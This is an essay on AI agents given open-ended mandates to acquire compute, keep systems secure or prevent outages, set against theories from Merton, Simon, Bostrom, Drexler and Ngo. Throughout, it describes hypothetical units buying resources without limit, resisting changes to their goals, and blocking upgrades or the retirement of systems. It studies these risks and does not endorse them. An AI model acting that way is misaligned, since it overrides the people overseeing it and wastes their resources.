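# AI units whose whole job is a means: resource acquisition, security and reliability as standing mandates

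## How a means becomes a unit's entire job

Large organizations have departments that exist so that others can do the organization's main work. A purchasing office orders supplies, a security team looks after locks and passwords, and an operations staff keeps the machines running. Organizations made of AI agents can be divided up the same way. An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with tools attached, that plans and takes actions such as running code or placing orders. One agent or group of agents might acquire computing power, while others handle security or keep everything running. Each of these units then works full time on something the organization wants only as a means, and sociologists, economists and AI safety researchers expect different results.

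A hypothetical firm sells appointment-booking software to medical clinics. Its top-level goal is to shorten patients' waits. A coordinator, who could be a person or an agent, divides up the work and settles conflicts, and a product team writes the software. The firm also has three AI units, each with a one-line instruction. The compute unit's is "acquire compute", meaning processor time, mostly on specialized chips that firms rent by the hour. The security unit's is "keep our systems secure", and the reliability unit's is "prevent outages". None of these instructions refers to clinics. They also have no end date and no result that would finish the work. An open-ended assignment of this kind is a standing mandate.

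### Ends, means, and means that suit almost any end

An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because, and only as far as, it serves another goal. An entry on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, gives an example of each. Opening a car door is an instrumental goal because people do it in order to drive somewhere. Eating chocolate is a terminal goal for somebody who enjoys it and needs no further reason to eat it.

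The same entry notes that adding up instrumental values gives no meaningful total, because the sum may count the same good twice. The compute that keeps the firm's booking software running is worth what the running software is worth, with no additional value for the compute itself. If a compute unit has its own score, such as the number of processors under contract, the firm counts that value a second time.

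*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless somebody explicitly counteracts the tendency. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) listed five convergent instrumental goals, which are means that would help an agent with almost any final goal: self-preservation, keeping its goals intact, better thinking, better technology, and more resources. Security isn't listed separately but appears as something to spend resources on, in the form of backup systems and perimeter defenses. The firm's units match the list fairly well, except that the reliability unit is instructed to keep the firm's service running rather than to preserve itself.

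### Three ways to buy the same chips

Suppose the firm wants to train a model that predicts which patients will miss their appointments, and the training needs 200 processors for six weeks. The firm could get them in at least three ways.

One agent, the planner, could run the whole project and rent the chips itself as a step in its plan. The computing company io.net already offers this kind of service. In a press release carried by The Green Sheet, its chief executive promises that an agent can find the best-priced processor for a job, rent it and manage it from start to finish.

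The project's leader could instead send a helper to get 200 processors for six weeks, by Friday and for no more than a stated sum. This task is bounded because it has a set result, a budget and a deadline. A modest target alone does not bound a task. Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources forever to check the count, and then to check the check, as long as checking had no downside for the agent and no other action had a greater expected benefit. A budget and a deadline at least limit how much an agent can spend and how long it can continue.

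The firm actually has a compute unit with a standing mandate, and for that unit the 200 processors are one purchase in a series with no end.

| | Planner buying for its own plan | Helper filling an order | Compute unit with a standing mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows what the compute is for | The agent that buys it | Whoever placed the order; the helper may know too | The coordinator and the product team; the unit can do its job without knowing |
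| What ends the buying | The plan has enough | The order is complete, or the money or time runs out | Nothing in the mandate; somebody outside has to step in |
| What happens when the purpose changes | The buying changes with the plan | The rest of the order may go to waste, up to its budget | The buying goes on until somebody rewrites the mandate |

If the firm abandons the missed-appointments model in week three, the planner no longer needs the chips and gives them back. The helper finished its order weeks ago, so the firm loses at most the rent for the rest of the six weeks. The decision doesn't affect the compute unit's instruction, because the 200 processors still count as acquired under its mandate even if they sit idle.

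Whether an agent treats compute as a subgoal or a final goal also affects how it responds to correction. Bostrom points out that an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns more, but has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, since it is less likely to achieve a goal it no longer has. For the planner, compute is a subgoal, and the planner loses nothing by dropping it. If acquiring compute were the unit's final goal, a memo from the coordinator saying "that's enough now" would threaten that goal. But it may not be the unit's final goal. Although the mandate gives no further reason for buying compute, a language model knows why firms buy it and may supply that reason itself. Experiments would have to show whether present agents do this.

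A firm could also write a stopping rule into the mandate, such as "keep capacity a fifth above last month's peak". The assignment would still have no end date, but it would have a ceiling. The reliability unit needs such a rule least, because outages can't go below zero, though the last few may be very expensive to prevent. The resource acquisition unit needs it most, because the amount of compute it could acquire has no natural limit. The security unit is somewhere in between, possibly closer to resource acquisition, because there is always another defense to add. In Bostrom's extreme case, a superintelligence that finds resources ever easier to acquire might keep improving its safeguards indefinitely, even at steeply declining returns, whereas a firm's security unit would exhaust its cloud budget much sooner.

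### What firms can already buy

Products similar to the reliability unit are on the market. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, sells one called AWS Ops Agent, known until recently as DevOps Agent. AWS says the agent begins investigating as soon as an alert comes in, at any hour, and studies past incidents for changes that would keep the same fault from recurring. Its job is effectively to prevent outages. Its customers include United Airlines and Capital One. Western Governors University, an online university, credits the agent with cutting the time to resolve one disruption from an estimated two hours to 28 minutes.

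The agent can read logs and form a diagnosis without approval, but it needs approval to change anything. It could not make changes at all until August 25, 2026. According to AWS's *What's new* log, this ability is off by default, and a record is kept of who approved each action. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the feature that same week on two staged network faults. The agent repaired a missing route after one click on "Approve". It could not restore a deleted firewall rule, because that operation was not on AWS's list of supported actions. According to documentation Takayama quotes, the customer sets a ceiling on the agent's permissions, and the agent receives temporary credentials that cover only the approved change. Even with approval, the agent cannot perform some operations, including deleting resources and altering the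 permission boundaries that constrain it.

AWS gives seven example faults, each with an immediate remedy the agent might propose. In four of them, the remedy is more capacity or a higher limit, such as extra write capacity for an overloaded database. So a mandate that mentions only outages already leads to requests for resources, though not always. In another example, the agent proposes an index that cuts the existing database's response time from about three seconds to under a tenth of a second.

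Microsoft's counterpart, Azure SRE Agent (for "site reliability engineering"), can do more. It can run nearly any command that an engineer could type into Azure, Microsoft's cloud, including commands that create or enlarge resources. According to Microsoft's documentation, the main limit is the permissions the customer grants, which start at read-only. The big exception is delete commands, which the agent never runs. This is sensible, since a wrongly deleted database may be gone for good, but it has an odd effect on resource-seeking. The agent can shrink a machine but not delete it, so whatever it creates stays until a person removes it.

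The default level of human approval has also fallen. In March 2026, incident response plans, which tell the agent how to handle a given kind of alert, defaulted to what Microsoft calls Review mode, in which a person approves the actions the agent proposes. By October, Microsoft's *Run Modes* page listed the default as Autonomous mode, in which the agent acts first and reports afterwards. The same page still recommends Review mode for production incidents and security alerts, so a customer who follows that advice has to change the default.

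On the security side, the AWS Security Agent reviews designs and code and runs penetration tests, which are staged attacks on the customer's own software to find its weaknesses. Each penetration test is a bounded task, although AWS (2026) advertises the testing as running "24/7". According to AWS, the customer names the target and proves ownership of it, the network blocks requests to anywhere else, and most runs finish within 16 hours. Customers can stop a run early, and they cannot schedule tests. Code review is closer to a standing mandate, because a customer can switch it on for every future proposed change. But the customer's security staff write the requirements the agent checks against, such as approved software libraries and rules for data access, and the agent submits its fixes as pull requests, which are edits that wait for a developer to accept them.

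A compute unit is much harder to find. The closest product may be ProsperOps, which buys cloud commitments, which are promises to pay for a certain amount of capacity in exchange for a discount. It analyzes usage around the clock, and the company advertises the purchases as automatic. It buys in small, frequent increments within limits the customer sets, and lets commitments expire if usage declines. The aim is to pay less for capacity the customer already uses. The company also refers to algorithms, so the product may not be an AI agent in the sense used here. AWS has a cost agent in preview that cannot buy anything. AWS's *Agent guardrail controls* limit its outside actions to creating or commenting on work tickets and posting messages in Slack. Holmes and McLaughlin report in *Agents Learn to Haggle Prices with Software Vendors* that the data company Cribl uses an agent that reads its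 contracts, works out where it may be overpaying, and drafts emails asking vendors for lower prices.

All of these purchasing products are assigned to save money. That is also a means, and a unit could conceivably overdo it, but it works against acquiring compute. The gap exists even though many agents use computing power. In an interview with Furrier (2026), *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift*, AWS chief executive Matt Garman calls agents "the super users of the cloud today". But they use computing power for the tasks they are given, which makes them planners or helpers.

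The imagined firm is therefore ahead of the market, though by more in some respects than in others. PitchBook's *Machine Economy Rising* (2026), an analyst note, scored 40 deployed agent products and gave them an average of 3.2 out of 5 for autonomy, short of what it would call true autonomous economic actors. It attributes the shortfall to limits on scope, controls, supervision and how long the agents keep running. For reliability agents, the limit on running time has mostly gone, and on Azure a customer can remove the approval step with a setting. Parts of the surrounding organization also exist. AWS says its Ops Agent can write instructions for a separate coding agent to carry out. When an incident spans several teams, one team's agent workspace can take the lead over the others. No product in this group gives an agent a budget and the sole task of getting more compute.

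Views differ on whether giving a unit the whole job of acquiring resources contains resource-seeking or builds it in. One can argue that it would make the firm safer, because all the buying would sit in one unit with one account, the product team's agents would have no reason to hoard chips, and a worried coordinator would know exactly what to switch off. But a planner that buys resources for some other goal stops when it has enough, while for this unit no amount would be enough. The sociologist Robert Merton described human offices in which a means gradually became an end. This unit's instructions would make buying an end from the first day.

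## Merton's view: means entrusted to an office turn into ends

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton published his essay on bureaucracy in 1940 and reprinted it with slight revisions in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). He started from the German sociologist Max Weber's description of the ideal bureaucracy, in which trained, salaried officials apply general rules and every office contributes to the organization's purposes. While Weber was mostly interested in what this structure achieves, such as precision and reliability, Merton examined its failures and concluded that some of them come from the reliability itself.

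Merton compared this to "trained incapacity", the economist Thorstein Veblen's term for a skill that becomes a blind spot when conditions change. In Merton's example, chickens that have learned that a bell means food will come just as promptly when a farmer rings it to gather them for slaughter, because coming to the bell had worked every time before.

### How devotion moves from the aim to the rule

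An organization can't count on officials who follow the rules only when they see the point. Merton therefore thought that discipline needs strong sentiments behind it, including devotion to duty and a keen sense of the limits of one's authority. To be safe, organizations instill stronger sentiments than the work requires, much as an engineer designs a bridge to carry more than its expected load. This extra pressure leads officials to transfer their devotion from the organization's aims to the particular behavior that the rules demand, and "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". Merton called this the displacement of goals.

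He summed up the process in four steps:

1. An effective bureaucracy needs officials who respond reliably and keep strictly to the regulations.
2. Their devotion turns the rules into absolutes, which they no longer see as relative to a set of purposes.
3. They then adapt poorly to special conditions that the people who drew up the rules did not clearly foresee.
4. The same elements that make the bureaucracy efficient in general therefore make it inefficient in specific instances.

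In the last step, Merton limits his claim to unusual cases, where bureaucracies fail because of the same features that make them efficient in general. The extreme example is the "bureaucratic virtuoso", who remembers every rule that binds him and so cannot help many of his clients.

Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the pilot on Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen, a Norwegian, declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. He then sailed with Byrd's American expedition, on a ship flying the American flag, to Little America, a part of Antarctica that Americans had explored and occupied. The bureau of naturalization held that he had been out of the country. Its officials said they could not assume Little America was American soil without taking a position on international questions outside their authority.

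The story comes from a 1931 newspaper report, which doesn't show what any official was thinking. The staff may have forgotten what the residence rule was for, or they may have understood it and decided that a naturalization office should not settle claims to Antarctica. Merton attributes the result to a strict regard for the limits of authority as well as to literal rule-following. Staying within one's authority is usually a virtue, and most firms would want an AI unit with a purchasing account to do so.

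### Where the attachment comes from

Merton traced the officials' sentiments to how bureaucracies treat their staff. Officials can expect a graded career, with promotion by seniority, regular raises and a pension, and they adapt their thoughts and feelings to that prospect. These rewards encourage them to conform and also make them worry too much about following the rules strictly, which leads to "timidity, conservatism, and technicism".

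Promotion by seniority also gives colleagues little reason to compete. They come to feel that they share a common destiny, and this esprit de corps often leads them to defend their own position instead of helping the public or their elected superiors. In an example Merton takes from A. L. Lowell's book on English government, staff who feel slighted by a newly elected official may withhold information, so that he makes mistakes and takes the blame. If he tries to control everything himself, they may bring him more documents than he can sign, let alone read.

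Merton attributed such resistance to pride in craft as well as self-interest. Officials who take pride in their work resist changes that other people impose on it. He saw the same pride in accounts of pickpockets, who enjoy pulling off a difficult theft despite the risk. Over time, procedures that began as technical aids can acquire a moral standing of their own.

Merton referred his readers to Gordon Allport for the psychology behind this. In 1937 Allport had described the functional autonomy of motives: a motive that begins as a means to something else can become self-sustaining and continue after the original reason has gone. Allport did not consider which social arrangements encourage this, and Merton presented his own essay as supplying that part of the explanation.

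The essay illustrates its argument with anecdotes and ends with a list of questions for empirical research. In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, the French sociologist Michel Crozier writes that later field studies by Philip Selznick, Alvin Gouldner, Peter Blau and others confirmed Merton's views. But he also points out that Merton doesn't discuss why bureaucracies don't all get steadily worse. If rigid officials cause trouble with the public, and managers respond with more rules, the officials should become even more rigid.

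Crozier also thought these sociologists relied too heavily on feelings, and he preferred to treat the members of an organization as independent actors, each with a strategy. Gouldner had already noticed that supervisors and workers both used rules as bargaining tools, which they could enforce or ignore as it suited them. Someone who insists on a rule to gain leverage may know exactly what the rule is for. This matters for the comparison with AI because the same rigid behavior can come from an official who has lost sight of a rule's purpose or from one who is using the rule to get something else.

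### When a whole department has its own goal

Merton was writing about officials. Selznick, and later James March and Herbert Simon, described how whole departments come to pursue their own goals. This is closer to the situation of the imagined clinic-software firm, with its compute, security and reliability units.

Selznick, who had been Merton's student at Columbia, wrote his 1949 book about the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency then at the height of its prestige as a model of democratic organization. Organizations delegate decisions to specialists to settle them on neutral technical grounds. In Crozier's summary, which draws on March and Simon, specialization then makes the experts more narrow-minded and more conscious of themselves as a caste, while outside economic interests begin to align with the caste's policies. The resulting problems seem to call for still more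 specialization, and the cycle repeats.

The people in a department do not behave entirely like an instrument, though leaders may set it up as one. According to *Philip Selznick* (Betz, 1964), Selznick held that people take part in organizations as whole persons, even when their assigned role covers only a small part of what they care about. They reinterpret the role and form informal groups to deal with problems the official structure doesn't provide for. Selznick called this the recalcitrance of the tools of action.

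Selznick also looked for what keeps such departments in check, a question Merton had left open. The TVA gave its own experts and outside interests a share in policy decisions, which he called co-optation. It also spread a common ideology through every level of the agency, which secured a minimum of loyalty. The clinic firm's nearest equivalent to that ideology might be a paragraph about waiting patients at the top of every unit's prompt.

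March and Simon's explanation, in *Organizations* (1958; second edition 1993), depends much less on loyalty or feeling. Simon came across the problem in Milwaukee in 1934–35, as he recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). The school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together. The heads of the two bodies seemed to agree on the program's aims, and neither seemed to be building an empire, but they argued constantly over how to divide money between maintenance and supervising children's play.

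The solution in Simon's economics textbooks was to shift money from one activity to the other until an extra dollar brought the same return in both. He found that the two managers couldn't do this because nobody could measure what a dollar spent on either activity produced. They didn't even agree on what a playground was. The public works administrator thought of it as a green space in a gray city, and the recreation administrator thought of it as a place where children could play together with adult help.

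People judge decisions by the goals they can connect to actions, a general principle that organization theorists call subgoal identification. When people cannot tell how an action affects the organization's main goal, they judge it by its effect on a lower-level goal. Simon added that knowledge, experience and surroundings influence which lower-level goal they choose, and that self-interest and the desire for power can too.

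Division of labor strengthens the effect. Jonaityte and Warglien explain in *Attention and organizations* that the economists and psychologists around March and Simon regarded attention as scarce. An organization copes with this scarcity by giving each member a task and directing that member's attention to it. The member then notices what bears on the task and misses other things, even without a pension or pride in the work.

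Simon supported this with a 1958 experiment with DeWitt Dearborn. They gave executives a written case about a company and asked about its main problems. Sales and accounting executives mostly identified a sales problem, while manufacturing executives identified a problem of internal organization. But in a 1997 replication, *The selective perception of managers revisited*, Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that managers perceived a broader range of problems when encouraged to identify more of them. At least some of the narrowness therefore depended on how the researchers asked the question, which suggests a simple precaution for AI units. Before approving another purchase, a coordinator could ask the compute unit what else might be slowing the clinics down.

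The clinic firm would have much the same difficulty as Milwaukee. Its top-level goal is shorter waits for patients, but waits also depend on staffing, how many patients turn up, and how long each consultation takes, so it would be hard to tell how many minutes of waiting one more processor saves. Processors and outages are easy to count. A coordinator who needs to know by Friday whether the compute unit is doing well will probably look at the number of processors.

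This need not be a mistake. Simon listed tangible subgoals among the sensible ways of dealing with problems too complex to solve directly. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations*, an online essay on his work, argues that he was too confident that a well-designed organization could break its higher goals into lower ones that remained consistent with them, and that he gave too little attention to conflicts of interest and disagreements between members.

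More computing power might help with some of this. An AI coordinator could search the firm's logs for a relationship between server delays and waiting times, and Simon expected advice on decision-making to change as computers improved. But better calculation would not have settled what a playground was. The reliability unit and the product team could have perfect data and still disagree about whether a good booking system never goes down or improves every week.

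### Drift and assignment

The first difficulty in applying Merton to the compute unit is that the unit starts at the second of his four steps. His officials begin with rules that serve a purpose and gradually stop seeing the connection, but the unit is told only to "acquire compute", so it has no stated purpose to drift away from.

A standing mandate is not strictly a case of goal displacement in Merton's sense, even if the outcome looks similar. Displacement could still occur elsewhere in the firm. The coordinator, whether a person or an agent, knows why the firm wants compute but could gradually come to treat the number of processors under contract as the thing that matters.

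The difference between drift and assignment has practical consequences, some of which favor the AI unit. Nobody at the naturalization bureau would have written down that the rules now mattered more than their purpose, so an outsider could only infer it from cases like Balchen's. An outsider can read the compute unit's instruction on its first day. A manager might also need years to alter an office's habits, whereas a coordinator can change the unit's behavior in a minute by rewriting its prompt, as long as nothing else is causing that behavior.

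An official who has come to treat rules as ends once knew what they were for, and a client or superior can appeal to that knowledge. An AI unit given a mandate but no reason for it has no such knowledge, unless the model supplies the reason from what it knows in general. Selznick's observation that people bring more to a role than it requires would then apply in a modified form, to the firm's advantage. But the model would also have a purpose that the mandate could displace.

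### Merton's officials do not expand

Merton's essay gives little support to the usual worry that a unit charged with acquiring resources will acquire too many. The officials he describes are timid. They cling to procedure, resist changes to their routine, and do less when in doubt. Nothing in the essay suggests that officials at the naturalization bureau wanted more staff or a larger building. Theories that do predict growth, such as economists' accounts of bureaus that maximize their budgets, rely on other motives.

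On Merton's argument, a unit can still grow if its rule calls for growth. An official who reads "acquire compute" literally, with no regard for its purpose, will keep acquiring compute, even without ambition, if the mandate has no stopping rule. But the same official would read the spending limit literally too. If the firm caps the unit at $50,000 a month, a unit like Merton's virtuoso would probably spend close to that every month, including the months when the clinics are closed for holidays, but never more. Merton's theory therefore suggests waste up to the limit but gives no reason to expect a unit to get around it. Anyone who fears that needs a different argument, such as Bostrom's claim that resources help with almost any final goal.

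Rigidity is a more natural worry for the other two units. Software updates sometimes cause outages, so a reliability unit told only to prevent outages has a reason to delay the product team's improvements. A security unit might log receptionists out after two minutes of inactivity, and a line would form at the desk while they retyped their passwords. Both units would be doing their jobs, and neither would need more processors, but patients would wait longer. These failures are closer to the ones Merton described than a growing stock of chips is.

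Software can also produce the Balchen problem without any sentiment. The AWS agent was in roughly the bureau's position when it could not restore a deleted firewall rule because the operation was missing from its list of supported actions. It had a diagnosis and a person willing to approve the repair, but no authority to carry it out. AWS's engineers presumably accepted this limitation to keep the agent from doing something worse. Like Merton's discipline, a strict list of permissions makes behavior reliable in ordinary cases but occasionally leaves the agent helpless in unusual ones.

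### What might take the place of a career

An AI unit has no pension or prospect of promotion, and whether it has anything like pride is too uncertain to base a prediction on. If Merton's process depends on these things, the analogy fails. But he was explaining why officials treat a rule as binding without looking at its purpose, and other causes could lead a model to do the same.

The closest counterpart to discipline is training to follow instructions. A developer who sells one model to thousands of firms can't foresee every task, so the model has to follow instructions reliably in all of them. This may give it a stronger tendency to comply than any particular job needs, like the margin of safety Merton described. The analogy is plausible but incomplete, since developers can also train a model to ask questions or to object when an instruction seems to defeat its own purpose. Merton's organizations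 had much less control over the sentiments they produced.

A prompt that leaves out the purpose of a unit's work might lead the unit to treat its means as an end, as long years in a back office can do to an official. Merton's officials met the people whose cases they were handling, and some of those people complained, but the compute unit might never receive a message from a clinic. Its inputs would be prices, contracts and requests for capacity, which would not show whether patients were waiting less.

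Grading is the most likely substitute for a career. Jonaityte and Warglien cite a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that paying employees more for one task draws their attention away from others. Other studies found that workers on piece rates were less likely to help their colleagues, and that effort often rose before an evaluation and fell afterward. By analogy, if the firm graded its compute unit on how many processors it had under contract, the unit might well neglect to cancel unused contracts.

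A grade affects a person because the person wants the reward, but it has to affect a model some other way. The firm might train the model further on its scores, mention the score in the prompt, or try several versions of the unit and keep whichever one bought the most. The last method doesn't require any version to have a motive, because the coordinator makes the selection. A score that is only displayed on a dashboard should have little effect on the unit, although it could still affect the coordinator.

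Esprit de corps is harder to find among AI units. The firm's units might run on copies of the same model, but that alone wouldn't give them a shared position to defend. The behavior that worried Lowell is easier to imagine. A coordinator who relies on the compute unit's own reports could receive too little information or far too much, simply because the unit reports what its mandate mentions.

In Allport's functional autonomy, a motive can outlive its reason because the person who holds it remains the same from one year to the next. An agent that starts each session from a prompt, with no memory of earlier sessions, lacks that continuity, and if the coordinator changes the prompt, the old mandate is gone. An agent that keeps notes could carry its old priorities forward in them. Further training on the unit's own measure would put the habit in the model itself, where it would survive a new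 prompt. A firm that wants to keep its units easy to redirect therefore has a reason to put the mandate in the prompt rather than train the model on it.

### A draft that applies Merton to language models

In April 2026 Lalitha A R, a researcher at iSRL, and Claude, Anthropic's language model, published a draft, *When the Means Become the End*, that makes the comparison directly. It begins with a request to a model to summarize a paper's relevance in a laboratory log. The model returned an entry with four headed sections, accurate claims and proper citations. The entry was supposed to show a reader six months later why the paper mattered, but it didn't.

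They call this failure "instrumental-terminal goal inversion". Their definition requires a prompt that states both a purpose and constraints meant to serve it, such as a required length or particular headings. Inversion occurs when the output meets the constraints but fails the purpose, because the model treated meeting the constraints as enough. The definition excludes factual errors, misunderstandings of the task, and cases in which the user never stated the purpose.

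Lalitha and Claude predict that the problem gets worse as the number of constraints rises, even if the purpose stays equally clear. They expect the opposite in people, because a template handles the formatting and leaves them more attention for the content. To test this, they propose giving models and people the same writing tasks in three versions, one with only the purpose, one with moderate structure, and one with many detailed requirements. Readers would then receive only the finished text and try to use it for its purpose, such as deciding whether a paper is worth reading. The draft reports no results.

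The main evidence they offer for the prediction comes from a 2023 study of agents shopping on the web, by Abishek Sridhar and colleagues. On tasks of more than 11 steps, an agent that used a single prompt both to process each page and to choose the next action scored 7.4, while a version that divided the work between a summarizer and an actor scored 38.2. The difference is large, but it doesn't test the prediction very well, because reading a cluttered web page is a different kind of burden from following a template. The result also counts slightly against worries about specialized units, since dividing the work made the agents better at reaching the overall goal. But the summarizer's output went straight to the actor and the job ended with the purchase, so neither part resembled a unit with a standing mandate.

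Lalitha and Claude are careful about psychology when they discuss Allport, whom they regard as the closest parallel. His example is a workman who continues to do careful work after his livelihood has stopped depending on it. The workman has acquired a motive, but in their view a language model has no motive in that sense. Its training rewarded well-formed documents, and a prompt full of structural requirements makes a well-formed document the most likely continuation. They are less careful about Merton's officials, who in their account choose to follow the rules and could have done otherwise. Merton wrote that people who remain attached to the rules seldom fully recognize the problem, so officials and models differ less than the draft suggests.

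The compute unit falls outside the draft's definition because its one-line mandate doesn't mention a purpose. If a firm added one, the unit would meet the definition. The firm could tell one copy of the unit to "acquire compute" and another to "acquire compute so that patients wait less", then tell both that the missed-appointments project is over. If both copies kept the 200 processors, the second would have shown something very like Merton's displacement. If only the first kept them, the problem would be the wording of the mandate.

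### Which parts of the analogy hold

March and Simon's explanation fits AI units better than Merton's does. It requires only that the unit's own goal is easy to measure and the top-level goal is not, which is true of the clinic firm whether its units are people or AIs. If they are right, it would help to have a better measure of how compute affects patients' waits, or a coordinator who regularly asks about things outside the unit's task. Merton's argument still helps predict when trouble will appear. A unit that follows its mandate reliably may look excellent for months, and the weakness will show when the firm's plans change in a way the mandate's author didn't foresee.

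The analogy is weakest in explaining resistance to change. Merton's officials resist change because they have spent careers in their offices and take pride in the work. A newly prompted AI unit has done neither, so Merton's essay would not explain why it resisted a change to its mandate, if it did. Bostrom's argument that agents protect their final goals might explain it, but only if the mandate had become a final goal for the model, and a job description alone doesn't establish that.

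## Two opposed answers from AI safety: limit the task, or share the purpose

The compute unit's mandate has no end date and gives no reason, and two arguments from AI safety suggest different ways to fix it. K. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that even extremely capable AI systems can be safe if each does a limited job that finishes, so a firm that followed him would give the unit smaller jobs. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in January 2025 that an agent leaves room for its colleagues' work when it pursues a means for the sake of an end they all share. A firm applying their argument would tell the unit the reason for its job.

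### Jobs that finish

When Drexler wrote his report, safety researchers mostly pictured advanced AI as a single agent with goals of its own, like the agents in Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments. He thought this poorly described what companies were building, which was mostly services such as translation and image recognition. He expected them to keep adding services, including services that develop other services, until the collection could do anything people wanted from a superintelligent agent. He called the result comprehensive AI services. A typical service, in his words, is "optimized to deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times".

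His main example is machine translation. Google's system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it receives, and that would remain true if it became far more intelligent. A better translator might need extensive knowledge of chemistry and history, but it would use that knowledge to translate the sentence. If it first acquired more servers, the customer would wait longer and pay more. Pursuing Bostrom's convergent goals would therefore make the service worse.

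Drexler says this requires developers to limit the objective in time and scope and to penalize resource use and unwanted side effects. Under those conditions, stronger optimization should leave a system less able to do anything outside its task, much as a race car can't carry a load of passengers.

Drexler accepts Bostrom's reasoning about agents without such limits. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later synthesis of his essays, he adds that such agents might also get around constraints. But he doesn't think capable AI must have goals of that kind. Bostrom held that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and Drexler points out that this includes goals limited to one short task.

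A task can have a narrow subject and still be unbounded. Around 1990 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked to Drexler that an agent trying to play the best possible game of chess could have a reason to turn every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. The agent's only subject is chess, but "best possible" has no upper limit. The mandate "acquire compute" also has a single subject and no upper limit.

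### Large projects in pieces

Shortening patients' waits is a much bigger task than translating a sentence. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler's January 2025 essay, divides large projects into four kinds of work. In the clinic-software firm, several AI models would propose plans and criticize each other's. One might suggest predicting missed appointments and another sending text reminders. People would choose between the plans, with AI advisers pointing out problems. Specialized agents would then carry out pieces of the plan, such as renting 200 processors for six weeks, on budget and on schedule. Other AI systems would track spending and milestones and report to people, who could change the plan.

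The people want shorter waits, but no agent in this arrangement has to pursue them for their own sake. The agent that rents the processors only has to fill an order. No one has to persuade it to accept a change of plan, because the plan already includes times for revising it. In *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, Drexler adds that the limits apply to an agent's authority and resources, not to its capability. The renting agent can be as capable as the firm likes, provided it is authorized to rent only 200 processors.

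Drexler doesn't extend this reassurance to whoever uses the services. In his 2019 report, he concedes that human organizations, or AI agents, that employ services would naturally pursue Bostrom's convergent goals "hotly". He thought people might well build agents with open-ended goals such as making money, which he considered an especially difficult problem. He also warned that linked services might develop agent-like behavior that nobody intended. So the firm's buyer may stop at 200 processors every time, while a coordinator pursuing growth sends it a new order every week.

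### Is "acquire compute" a service?

Drexler includes "supplying necessary resources" among the supporting tasks he considers bounded in scope and duration. Each of the compute unit's purchases meets his definition, but its standing mandate does not, because it never finishes. The mandate also leaves out the word "necessary", which in his phrase implies that somebody has worked out what the firm needs before the supplier starts buying.

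The compute unit can start its next purchase itself, because one more processor always counts as progress, whereas a translation service finishes one sentence and waits for a customer to send another. The difference is therefore not only the lack of an end date, since a translation service may also run for years. If the compute unit could buy only when the product team asked, it would be much closer to a service in Drexler's sense, even if the arrangement lasted a decade.

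By that test, the reliability unit's job is mixed. Restarting a crashed server is a bounded task that begins with a fault and ends with the repair. But "prevent outages" also calls for work when nothing has gone wrong, and the unit could always add another spare server or hold back another risky update. The security unit's job has the same problem. Drexler treats security as a service separate from what it protects, and he expects it to let owners upgrade and replace their software as well as preserve it. On his account, a security unit that refused to let the firm retire an old booking server would be doing its job badly, but the instruction "keep our systems secure" doesn't rule out such a refusal.

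His other safeguard, charging a system for the resources it uses, also works oddly for the compute unit. He writes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that for bounded tasks, optimization means minimizing resource consumption. For a translator, compute is a cost of producing text, but the compute unit's product is more compute. The unit could use a few cents' worth of processing to write two emails that commit the firm to 10,000 processors. The firm would therefore have to charge the unit for what it buys as well as what it uses, which is one reason economists would use prices and budgets.

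Greater capability makes the problem worse here, because a unit assigned to acquire compute finds more chips as it improves, whereas a translator still stops once it has produced a better sentence. Drexler's claim that stronger optimization brings stronger constraints is explicitly about bounded tasks, so it doesn't apply here.

To follow his model, the firm would have to break up the compute unit. One agent would forecast how much capacity the firm needs, a person would approve the forecast, a buyer would fill the order, and a monitor would report idle chips. This is feasible, but somebody would have to decide what is necessary every time, and the firm may have set up the unit to avoid that work.

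### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo published *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a critique of the model, after several conversations with Drexler. He argued that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a single unified agent.

Part of Ngo's case is that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he revised it as he went. He couldn't see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. Forecasting the clinic firm's capacity is probably easier to divide than writing an essay, but a good forecaster would still need to know about the software, the clinics and the price of chips all at once.

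Ngo's point about oversight applies more directly to the firm. A person or an AI has to assign services to new problems and combine their results. An AI overseer would need to understand the world broadly and follow complicated plans over long periods, so Ngo doubted that it would be bounded. If it had goals of its own, it could use the services to pursue them. In the clinic firm, the overseer is the coordinator. Splitting the compute mandate into orders moves the open-ended part of the job to the coordinator, which has to decide how many orders to place.

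Ngo guessed that Drexler would answer by dividing the overseer into bounded services too. They would then disagree about whether such an overseer could keep up with a unified one. That depends on how well AI systems can coordinate divided work, which is hard to settle by argument.

He also expected firms to remove people from the process to save time and money. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, the firm has little reason to keep the executive. The firm might eventually give a combined AI system a goal such as "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats. But Drexler expected the pressure to remove people to be weaker for strategic decisions than for split-second ones, because speed matters less and people have time to evaluate advice. In routine operations, this pressure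 is already visible in Microsoft's reliability agent, which now acts first and reports afterwards by default.

Ngo was sympathetic to much of the model. He thought services might replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a unified superhuman system, and that a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe. His main doubt was whether the model would still hold for the much more powerful systems that worried him most.

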